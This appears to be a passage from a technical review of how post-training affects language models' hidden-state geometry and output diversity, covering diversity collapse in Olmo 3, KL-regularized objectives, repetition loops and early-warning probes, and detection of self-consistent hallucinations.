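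Effective rank and pass@256 declined over the same training run, and Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. This evidence comes from one run on one benchmark, and pass@k counts solved problems, not different ways of solving them. Still, the decline in pass@k seems to be common, as *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes falling multi-attempt performance alongside rising single-attempt accuracy as a frequent result of RLVR.

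In Li and colleagues' SFT experiment, by contrast, higher effective rank accompanied worse performance on unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one set of dialogues, Anthropic-HH. The checkpoints with longer pretraining had higher effective rank. With longer pretraining, the loss on held-out Anthropic-HH dialogues improved, but the loss on a different set, AlpacaFarm, did not. The fine-tuned model's win rate against a copy trained on AlpacaFarm, as judged by another language model, fell from 14 to 9 percent. Because the checkpoints also differed in the amount of pretraining, the experiment does not show that higher rank caused the result. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

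### Where Olmo 3 loses its output diversity

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined models' answers instead of their hidden states. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all derived from one base model. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering, and its SFT data consist of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models. The Instruct line answers directly and learns from a broader mix of sources. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models are trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

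The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They removed any written-out reasoning and used a separate, fixed model to turn each final answer into a vector that reflects its meaning. They measured semantic diversity as the average cosine distance between the 16 vectors. The table shows the diversity left after each training stage as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks.

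| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93 |

After SFT, the Think model retained 38 percent of the base model's diversity and the Instruct model retained 62 percent. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, so the additional training on broader data raised diversity from 38 to 62 percent. SFT can therefore increase or reduce the diversity of a model's answers, depending on the data and on the state of the model beforehand.

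Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep loss of diversity in the Think line to its two teachers, whose answers cover a small part of the possible range. This is plausible, but the two lines also differ in starting point and format, and two lines are too few to isolate the effect of the data. The researchers tested one aspect of the format by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy dropped, by 32 percent on the coding test HumanEval, but diversity stayed nearly as low as before, rising slightly only on stories and on instructions with checkable constraints. The narrowing therefore comes mostly from the trained weights, not from writing out the reasoning when answering.

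The 93 percent for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because these models also changed little in other respects. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they scored 50 to 61 percent, against 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. In one case within the Instruct line, however, reinforcement learning removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

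Other comparisons confirm that post-trained models give less varied answers than base models. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, then grouped answers that shared many word pairs. The base model's answers formed an average of 9.3 groups per question, and the instruction-tuned model's formed 3.6. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a similar loss of semantic diversity in stories and finds that larger instruction-tuned models generally write less varied ones.

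The studies disagree about how variety in wording changes. In Olmo 3, the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length, stayed stable or rose while the meanings of the outputs converged. On story prompts, this measure rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the models use varied vocabulary to express the same content. Part of the increase may instead come from less repetition within each text. A base model that loops produces few distinct word sequences, so reducing the looping would raise the measure even if the stories had grown more alike.

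### Removing wrong answers or narrowing the right ones

Diversity may fall partly because the model makes fewer mistakes. To separate this effect from a real loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers. They computed semantic diversity once over all 16 answers ($D_a$) and once over only the correct ones ($D_c$), when there were at least two. They then asked how much of the fall in $D_a$ also appeared in $D_c$.

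For example, suppose $D_a$ falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and $D_c$ from 0.20 to 0.08. The total loss is 0.20, of which 0.12, or 60 percent, is genuine narrowing among correct answers. The other 40 percent occurs because wrong answers disappeared, and these had differed from the right ones and from each other.

The share of the diversity loss that came from narrowing among correct answers varied widely by task. It was 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 57 to 64 percent in mathematics. In coding, it was 38 percent on MBPP and less than 10 percent on HumanEval. An alarm based on the diversity of all answers would therefore have gone off on HumanEval mainly because the model had improved.

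They also calculated the Vendi score, which applies the effective-rank formula to the similarities among the 16 answers. It runs from 1, when all answers are identical, to 16, when they are completely different. The vectors come from the separate model that reads the answers, so the score measures Olmo's behaviour, not its hidden states. On average, the score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final models. Among correct answers, the base model scored 1.7, with about 8.5 correct answers per problem, and the post-trained models scored 1.3 to 1.6 on most tasks, with about 15 correct answers per problem on GSM8K. The score tends to rise with the number of answers, so the real gap is probably larger.

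Losing output diversity reduces the practical benefit of majority voting, where a system samples several answers and returns the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 percent and Think's by 0.4 percent. Think had little room to improve, so comparing models with equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning both scored about 49 percent. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 percent from voting, compared with 7 percent for the Think model.

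Agreement did not always indicate correctness. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception. Stories have no right answer to converge on, but their diversity still fell by 63 percent in both lines. A judge model nevertheless preferred the new stories to the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons.

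### Wider representations with narrower answers

The two studies do not support a simple link between homogeneous representations and homogeneous answers. Effective rank rose during SFT and DPO in Tülu, but these were the stages in which Olmo 3's answers lost most of their diversity. Reinforcement learning lowered effective rank in Tülu, but it slightly increased semantic diversity in the Think line of Olmo 3.

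The models and training data differ, so both results could be right without providing evidence about a common mechanism. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) allows a closer comparison. It covers Tülu 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and two sizes of Olmo 3, and Li and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 recipe for SFT and DPO to obtain their intermediate checkpoints. Answers to 100 prompts were already strongly alike after SFT, and the distributions overlapped with those after later stages. So in nearly the same model, SFT apparently widened the representations of web texts but left the answers to each prompt very similar. This result fits poorly with Li and colleagues' suggestion that the expansion under SFT and DPO might encourage exploratory behaviour.

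The two findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared the hidden states for different texts, while output diversity is the variation among several answers to one prompt. A model could represent different prompts very differently, giving it a high effective rank across prompts, and still have zero output diversity because it answers each prompt the same way every time.

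Output diversity can even almost disappear without any change in the geometry. Suppose training multiplies every final hidden state by five. The shares of variance and the angles between vectors stay the same, so the usual statistics, such as effective rank and average cosine similarity, don't change. But the scores for the next token also grow fivefold. If one of two possible tokens had a score one point above the other, its probability rises from 73 to 99 percent.

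No study seems to have measured both hidden states and output diversity at the same SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints. Such a study is needed, preferably using the same prompts for both measurements. Li and colleagues come close for RLVR, but they measure pass@k instead of diversity. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) measures both geometry and wording in models after "hyperfitting", which means fine-tuning for many epochs on a small set of texts. Effective dimension increased in the late layers of all four base models, and the vocabulary of the generated text became more varied. In one Llama model, the ratio of distinct words to total words nearly doubled by epoch 20. This association is in the expected direction, but the researchers always selected the most probable token, which produces the same text every time a prompt is run. The result therefore concerns variety within one text, not variety among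 several answers.

### Explanations in the training objective

Diversity loss may not need an explanation in terms of representations at all. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace it to the goal that reinforcement learning usually pursues. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best possible policy then gives an answer $y$ the probability

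$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability under the reference model. Comparing two answers $a$ and $b$ removes the constant of proportionality:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Small differences in reward therefore become large differences in probability when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.01$, a reward that is 0.1 higher multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other's by about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues mention values of $\beta$ as low as 0.001.

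If two answers earn the same reward, training does not change the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives a common correct solution with a probability of 30 percent, a rare correct one with 0.3 percent, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Once training has removed the wrong answers, the common solution has a probability of 99 percent and the rare one 1 percent. The model is then always correct but almost always gives the same solution, as the objective requires.

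GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy based on this formula. Two answers become equally likely if the less probable one receives an extra reward of $\beta \ln(\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(b))$. In the example, the rare solution needs only a small extra reward, 4.6 times $\beta$. Adjusting the rewards of good answers this way made the outputs of language models and molecule-design models more diverse without reducing quality. This is stronger support than the formula alone, because they changed only the rewards.

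The formula can explain why answers become alike, but not why Tülu did worse at pass@256. With rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong answers, the optimal policy makes every correct answer at least as likely as before, so pass@k cannot fall at any $k$. In the example, the probability of the rare correct solution rose from 0.3 to 1 percent. The loss at pass@256 presumably comes from the way training approaches the optimum. Training uses a limited number of sampled answers, in which rare solutions may never appear, and updates from one problem affect answers to others.

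Researchers also disagree about how much the KL penalty contributes to mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimal policy gives every answer a non-zero probability if the reference model does. It uses the same formula as GX-Chen and colleagues. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since an answer with a probability of one in a billion is still possible but will almost never appear in 16 samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. On this view, weakening the penalty should make collapse worse.

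Neither version accounts for the largest losses of diversity in Olmo 3. SFT removed most of the Think line's diversity, and it has no reward or KL penalty. A more natural explanation for that loss is the one by Karouzos and colleagues, that a model trained to imitate a narrow set of answers learns a narrow distribution. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses no KL penalty either. The argument of GX-Chen and colleagues fits DPO better, because DPO's training objective uses the same kind of comparison with a reference model as a KL penalty does. In the Instruct line, DPO removed a further 23 percent of the base model's diversity.

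Part of the convergence may also predate post-training. According to *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, base models converge on the same preferred answers when the prompt leads them to behave like an assistant. SFT would then mainly bring out a preference that pretraining had already created. The usual comparison with a freely sampling base model would also be somewhat misleading, because part of the base model's variety comes from not settling on the role of an assistant.

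### Sequential post-training and the ability to learn later tasks

Homogenization might matter even if it has no effect on present answers, by making a model harder to train further. Liu and colleagues investigated this in May 2026. They put small open models through a series of fine-tuning stages, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. After each stage, they measured hidden states on a fixed set of 12,000 prompts with reference answers. They also trained a copy briefly on a task it had not seen before and recorded its score. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with effective rank as a fraction of its maximum:

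| Checkpoint | Effective rank | Target score | Score on the later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 54.2 | 71.0 |
| After general SFT | 0.71 | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| After mathematics | 0.66 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| After code | 0.63 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| After safety | 0.58 | 70.1 | 60.7 |

Performance on the trained tasks rose from 54.2 to 70.1, while effective rank and the ability to learn something new, measured by the later-task score, both declined at every stage. Across the five checkpoints, effective rank and later-task score had a correlation of 0.99. A final refresher on general instructions raised effective rank to 0.64 and the later-task score to 65.2. If this result held up, effective rank could be used to detect a loss of learning ability that the trained-task score doesn't show.

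These figures deserve little weight. With five successive checkpoints, any quantity that changes steadily will correlate almost perfectly with any other that does, including the number of stages. Liu and colleagues describe a regression meant to show that the geometry predicts later learning beyond what the target score and the amount of training predict, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives its coefficients or confidence intervals. They also describe a secondary analysis of output diversity but report no numbers from it. They write that the target score improves monotonically, although it falls from 67.5 to 66.9 after the code stage.

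The absolute values are also hard to reconcile with other measurements. The values in the table range from 58 to 74 percent of the maximum, while those in Wang's audit of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B reached at most 30 percent, and only after he rescaled every token. Liu and colleagues do not report rescaling tokens.

Their results also contradict those from Tülu, where SFT and DPO raised effective rank. In their own experiments, SFT lowered it, and preference training made hidden states more similar in direction. Several differences in method could explain the disagreement. They pooled all the tokens of each text, whereas Li and colleagues used only the last one. They also trained with LoRA, which restricts each update to a few directions, and their fine-tuning data was narrower than Tülu's broad instruction data. Whether SFT raises or lowers effective rank therefore remains unsettled and may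 well depend on the training recipe.

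## Measurements during generation: repetition and looping

OLMo-2's barely trained checkpoint looped on every prompt, but well-trained models also get stuck in loops. Their weights don't change during generation, so the cause must lie in how the model responds to the text so far. Because repeated text itself produces similar hidden states, homogenization is a useful warning only if it begins before the text visibly repeats.

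### How a loop sustains itself

If a sentence appears twice in a text, the model usually assigns a higher probability to a third copy, and each new copy raises that probability further. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's predictions look fairly normal at the start of a loop and become more confident as the loop continues.

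Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, express the chance of staying in a loop as a ratio. Let $a$ be the total probability of the tokens that continue the loop and $e$ that of the tokens that leave it, counting only tokens that the sampling procedure may pick. The chance of staying for one more step is

$$\rho = \frac{a}{a+e}$$

Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to stay in a loop. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if one token continues the loop with probability 70 percent and another leaves it with probability 30 percent, the chance of staying is 70 percent at temperature 1, 84 percent at 0.5 and 97 percent at 0.25. If these probabilities are the same at every step, the chance of staying for 20 steps rises from 0.1 percent to 3 percent and then to 52 percent. At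 temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model always picks the most probable token, so it cannot leave the loop until another token becomes more probable.

Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 90 percent. Once the token that continues a loop reaches that threshold by itself, no other token can be sampled at that step.

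Lee and colleagues had a Llama model continue Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens and counted a text as repetitive if one short phrase made up most of it. Greedy decoding produced repetitive text in 26.6 percent of cases and top-p sampling in 5.9 percent. They then replaced only the first two tokens of each loop with likely alternatives and let the model continue. The rates fell to 10.8 and 0.7 percent, so a loop often depends on one or two choices at its start.

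Lee and colleagues point out that pruning a model can increase repetition even when prediction error and task accuracy hardly change, so held-out loss alone can be a poor check for it. After they pruned and fine-tuned the model, about 63 percent of the texts it generated with greedy decoding became repetitive.

### Why reasoning models loop

Loops are a particular problem for reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested several on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher whose solutions it had learned to imitate, looped in 4 percent. The smaller model also looped more often on hard problems (51 percent) than on easy ones (13 percent).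 A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop just as rarely, so the researchers conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

They demonstrated two such errors in small transformers that learned to find a path through a graph. In the first experiment, the training examples took the correct next step 70 percent of the time and returned to the start 30 percent of the time. At a junction with five branches, a model that cannot identify the correct branch spreads the 70 percent over all five, so each gets 14 percent, while returning to the start keeps its 30 percent. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the start repeatedly, although the correct step was the most common one in training. Only about 5 percent of greedy attempts reached the goal, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

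In the second experiment, the branches in the examples were picked at random from five options, so the model should have rated all five equally. Instead it slightly favoured one, and its top choice stayed the same between successive visits in 80 percent of cases. Its second choice stayed the same in 60 percent. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model was not simply copying its own earlier moves.

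Raising the temperature breaks such loops but does not correct the errors that cause them. In a version of the first experiment, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

The first kind of error could result from homogenization. Pipis and colleagues argue that a model will spread its probability in this way whenever its representation merges contexts that call for different continuations. Their experiments change the task rather than the representation, so the link to homogenization remains a hypothesis.

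### The correlation dimension

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, made the most direct attempt to connect looping with a geometric collapse. At each step $i$ of a text, they record a vector $x_i$ with the logarithms of the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which they compress to 10,000 numbers. After $t$ steps, they calculate the share of all pairs of steps whose vectors are closer together than a distance $\varepsilon$:

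$$C(\varepsilon) = \frac{2}{t(t-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\big(\|x_i - x_j\| < \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $C(\varepsilon)$ grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^d$, then $d$ is the correlation dimension. When points are spread along a line, doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles the share of close pairs, so $d$ is 1. On a plane the share quadruples, so $d$ is 2. Du and Tanaka-Ishii estimate $d$ as the slope of $\log C(\varepsilon)$ against $\log \varepsilon$ for distances between 500 and 1,200.

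A loop lowers this slope because the model's predictions recur. When a sentence repeats, steps at the same place in different copies have very similar vectors, so they count as close pairs even at the smallest distance $\varepsilon$. The share of close pairs therefore starts high and grows less as $\varepsilon$ increases.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, exact loops became more common and the average dimension fell as the temperature decreased. The same happened when the researchers adjusted the temperature at every step to keep the entropy of the next-token probabilities constant. Loops therefore do not require a gradual loss of entropy, and an alarm based only on entropy would have missed them in these runs. At an entropy target of 2.0, exact loops were less common but the dimension still fell. Du and Tanaka-Ishii attribute this to looser repetition, such as a text on Heidegger that repeats one sentence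 pattern with a different term each time.

In one plotted run, the dimension dropped sharply, while the proportion of distinct token pairs fell only after the repetition had become explicit. The paper does not report a typical lead time, and one run cannot establish one.

The values also depend on the chosen distances. Their earlier paper, *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025), found that well-trained models converge on a dimension of about 6.5 for natural text. It used distances of roughly 100 to 500, so the 6.5 figure is not comparable with the threshold of 8 in the newer experiments.

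### Damping a persistent direction

Du and Tanaka-Ishii looked for the cause in the value cache, where a model stores the value vectors of past tokens for later attention steps. They searched for directions along which these vectors change slowly. If $z_t$ is the centred component of token $t$'s value vector along some direction, its persistence is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{average of } z_{t+1} z_t}{\text{average of } z_t^2}$$

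A value near 1 means that the component hardly changes from one token to the next, and a value near 0 means that one token's component is of little use for predicting the next one's.

In a run that collapsed, the highest persistence rose towards 1 in some layers while the second highest fell towards 0, so a single direction came to dominate. The highest persistence was also close to 1 in most layers of a healthy run, so the rise alone would be a poor warning sign. The persistence of the other directions in the healthy run mostly stayed between 0.5 and 0.8, so the fall in the second-highest value distinguishes the two runs more clearly. This comparison relies on only one run of each kind.

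Their intervention, reinforced mode regulation, finds directions with a persistence above 0.8 and shrinks the cached values along them, more strongly for recent tokens. The idea came from a toy system in which the average of past positions influenced the next move. At low temperature the system got stuck in one half of its space, and slightly shrinking the average at each step freed it.

The method was tested on continuations of the first 1,000 tokens of an encyclopedia article on Heidegger. A run counted as free of collapse if its correlation dimension stayed above 8. An entropy target of 1.0 means the next token is about as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely options.

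| Setting | Tokens generated | Runs without collapse, ordinary decoding | Runs without collapse, with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 1,000 | 8% | 56% |
| Entropy target 1.0 | 1,000 | 5% | 33% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 4,000 | 6% | 99% |

Damping the same number of random directions with the same strength helped less, so the choice of directions matters.

### Whether damping reduces repetition

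The experiment is good evidence that the persistent directions influence the correlation dimension, but weaker evidence that damping them makes the text less repetitive. The dimension is computed from the model's next-token probabilities, so it partly measures the text itself.

With a threshold of 8, the measure may even work much like a repetition counter. A dimension of 8 requires the share of close pairs to grow by a factor of $2.4^8$, or about 1,100, as the distance increases 2.4 times, from 500 to 1,200. The share cannot exceed 1, so if more than one pair in 1,100 is already close at a distance of 500, the dimension will usually be below 8. A 30-token sentence that occurs twelve times in a record of 2,000 steps can supply enough close pairs on its own.

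Because the same dimension is used to measure success, damping could score well by disturbing the model's predictions just enough to stop them from recurring, even if the text did not improve. Separate counts of exact loops only partly rule this out. They confirm that the dimension is lower in conditions with more loops, but they cover different levels of randomness under ordinary decoding and don't compare damped runs with undamped ones.

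Du and Tanaka-Ishii also had two language models grade the runs that stayed above the threshold. The grades did not differ significantly between damped and ordinary runs, so damping does not seem to harm text that is already healthy. But the two models' scores for the amount of new information in the 1,000-token texts were far apart. The DeepSeek model's scores averaged about 7 out of 10, while GPT-5-mini's averaged 2.5 for ordinary runs and 2.2 for damped ones. The grading instructions reserve scores below 3 for major failures, so by GPT-5-mini's scores, a text can stay above the threshold and still add very little new information.

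The main results come from one prompt, but the appendix extends them to 60 texts, with 96 continuations of 4,000 tokens each. Damping kept the dimension higher for most of these texts, and also when two instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, continued the Heidegger article. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one prompt or model. However, these additional results again cover only the dimension. Counting exact loops with and without damping would be an easy and much more convincing test.

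### Does the internal change come first?

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (August 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues tracked activations inside the feed-forward blocks token by token. In each of 23 models, they selected the 20 to 61 coordinates that best distinguished repetitive from ordinary text, then plotted each token's position along the two directions in which those coordinates varied most. Their repetition detector looked for a ten-token sequence that occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens.

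Ordinary and repeated tokens mostly occupied different regions of these plots. Increasing the selected activations made every tested model repeat itself more, so the coordinates contribute to repetition rather than merely reflecting it. In several of the nine plotted examples, the shift towards the repetitive region began while the model was first writing the phrase it later repeated, before the text contained any repetition.

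Wang, Yang and colleagues do not report how often the shift precedes repetition in a larger sample, or how often the same shift occurs in ordinary text without a loop following. The shift also gives little warning when the repeated phrase is short, because the warning period lasts at most from the start of the first copy to the start of the second.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, report much longer lead times in reasoning models. They compared the hidden states of the same token, such as "But" at the start of a paragraph, across successive cycles of a loop, and the cosine similarity approached 1. Identical text alone would be expected to produce this. They also averaged the hidden states of each sentence and sorted the sentences of a text into 200 clusters. In the example they plot, the model began cycling through the same few clusters while its wording still varied,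 and only later repeated itself word for word. Pipis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which OpenThinker3-1.5B kept rederiving the same fact before it got stuck on one sentence.

Duan and colleagues built an alarm on this pattern. A linear classifier gives each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$ for how much its hidden states resemble those in a loop, and the alarm keeps a running sum:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

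The constant $r$ is the average score in texts without loops. Brief peaks therefore fade from the sum, while persistently high scores accumulate. The alarm goes off when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences.

In eight reasoning models, the alarm detected 64 to 76 percent of loops before the verbatim repetition started, with an average lead of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also went off on 24 to 34 percent of texts without loops, which would be a serious problem in ordinary use. At one model's rates of 76 and 28 percent, 1,000 texts of which 50 loop would produce 38 correct warnings and 266 false ones. Frequent false alarms also make the long lead less impressive, since an alarm that goes off at random will sometimes do so long before a loop. Duan and colleagues did not compare their alarm with random alarms or a repetition counter.

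### Comparison with a plain repetition counter

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues made this comparison in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (November 2026), using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts, and people checked where each loop in the test responses began. They set each alarm's threshold so that it went off on at most 5 percent of healthy validation responses.

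The main candidate was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the coordinates of a hidden state. The researchers trained it to raise an alarm from 256 tokens before the start of a loop onwards. For each method, the table shows the share of detected loops whose first alarm came before the loop started. The number in brackets is the median position of the first alarm, in tokens from the start of the loop. A negative number means the median alarm came before the loop started.

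| Signal | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 66% (−172) | 59% (−137) | 26% (+108) |
| Share of recent text that repeats earlier text | 30% (+148) | 36% (+231) | 20% (+192) |
| Count of repeated token sequences | 14% (+187) | 30% (+156) | 7% (+156) |
| Low next-token entropy | 11% (+536) | 12% (+964) | 8% (+496) |
| Random alarms | 25% (+985) | 34% (+632) | 17% (+1,254) |

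The probe warned of most loops in advance in two models. The text counters did little better than random alarms at warning early, although they detected far more loops overall. Their poor early warning is partly due to definition, because De Negri and colleagues date a loop from the first token of its first copy, and a counter cannot detect a loop until text repeats in the second.

The probe's lead is also fragile. On prompts from sources absent from its training data, it warned of only 20 percent of the loops in Llama and 12 percent in Mistral. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after the point where healthy responses ended, so the probe may partly respond to text length.

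A counter saves nearly as much computation as a warning before the loop. The median loop in Apertus ran for about 3,300 tokens before it hit the limit, and the two counters typically went off 148 and 187 tokens into the loop. Stopping there would avoid roughly 95 percent of the wasted computation. The software could then return to the start of the loop and change the first tokens. Lee and colleagues removed most loops this way in their experiment. A warning before the loop is more useful when users read the text as the model writes it.

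A probe trained on hidden states from labelled loops can therefore warn of looping usefully earlier than a repetition counter, but so far only in some models and on familiar kinds of prompts. The probe also doesn't measure homogenization. Nobody seems to have tested effective rank, average cosine similarity or correlation dimension against a repetition counter at a fixed false-alarm rate, so there is no good evidence yet that any of them would warn earlier.

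## Measurements on questions and answers: factual and reasoning errors

A warning from the hidden states would be more valuable for factual and reasoning errors than for repetition, because loops are easy to see in a text, while a wrong answer usually reads like a right one. The warning is also harder to define for these errors, because a good model gives some inputs similar hidden states and others different ones.

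### Several answers to one question

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested how well the spread of hidden states across ten answers, sampled at temperature 1, reveals hallucinations. They measured the spread with "effective rank" (the RankMe formula), where a high score signals a hallucination. The score runs from 1, when all ten vectors point the same way, to 10, when they are perpendicular and equally long.

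Suppose that answers with the same meaning have identical vectors, and answers with different meanings have perpendicular vectors of equal length. Ten answers then score 2 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 1.75 if they split nine to one. A single answer with a different meaning therefore raises the score three quarters as much as an even split does.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over four sets of questions covering general knowledge, biomedicine and reading comprehension.

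| Model | Effective rank | Eigenscore | Semantic entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.616 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.637 |

Eigenscore is another measure of spread, computed from the same hidden states. Semantic entropy is computed from the text of the answers. A second model groups the answers by meaning, and the score is high when they are spread over many groups. Token entropy averages the answering model's uncertainty about each next token.

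Effective rank has the best average on all three models, but its lead over semantic entropy is at most 0.005. Sampling 20 answers instead of 10 raised its average on the smaller Llama model from 0.764 to 0.783, and semantic entropy gained about as much. The hidden states thus add very little information beyond the meanings of the answers. The main advantage of effective rank is that it is faster, taking 9.5 seconds per question compared with 11.7 for semantic entropy, because it needs no second model. On reading comprehension, semantic entropy did better for two of the three models.

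Wang, Wei and colleagues also looked for a signal within a single answer, which would make repeated sampling unnecessary. They computed the effective rank over three neighbouring layers at a time and averaged the results. The average was around 1.9 for nearly all answers, right or wrong, and its AUROC was only about 0.57.

### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement between answers indicates how confident a model is, but a model can be confident and wrong. Ten identical wrong answers score as low as ten identical correct ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that models hallucinate with low uncertainty when their knowledge is wrong or outdated, but their AUROCs do not separate these cases from the others.

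Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, did separate self-consistent errors from errors that varied between samples. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if it was the model's most probable answer and all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning. For each combination of four models and two question sets, they built one test whose errors were all self-consistent and another whose errors all varied. The table shows the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations.

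| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Trained probe on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The failure of semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. If all the wrong answers in a test get the lowest possible score, and so do 90 percent of the right ones, the AUROC is 0.45, because ties count as half. The same reasoning should apply to effective rank, although nobody seems to have tested it on such errors. Its vectors also vary with wording, so the scores would not be exactly tied, but there is no obvious reason why differences in wording should reveal whether an answer is true.

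The probe, a small network trained on answers labelled right or wrong, does much better. The hidden states therefore contain some information about truth that the similarity between answers misses. Another model's hidden states can add to this information. When Llama 3.1 70B was given Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, combining probes on both models raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.879. This works because different models rarely share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

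In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that vary between samples became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Measures of agreement between samples therefore miss a larger share of larger models' errors.

### Whether fine-tuning makes errors look reliable

Fine-tuning that narrows a model's answers could enlarge this blind spot. *The Alignment Tax* comes closest to testing this directly. It sampled ten answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B to each of 790 questions about popular misconceptions. For 40 percent of the questions, all ten answers were similar enough in wording to form a single group. Semantic entropy is the same for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5, while token entropy still reached 0.60.

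On a subset of 200 questions, the share of questions with a single group was 1 percent for the base model and 28.5 percent for the instruction-tuned one. The increase varies greatly between training recipes. In one series of models built on Mistral, the share rose from 0 to 1.5 percent after SFT and to 4 percent after DPO, and in Tülu 3 it ended at 0.5 percent. Answer length may also matter. On 50 questions, the share fell from 32 to 8 percent when the answer limit rose from 40 to 200 tokens, although in a larger test it was still 33.5 percent at 200 tokens.

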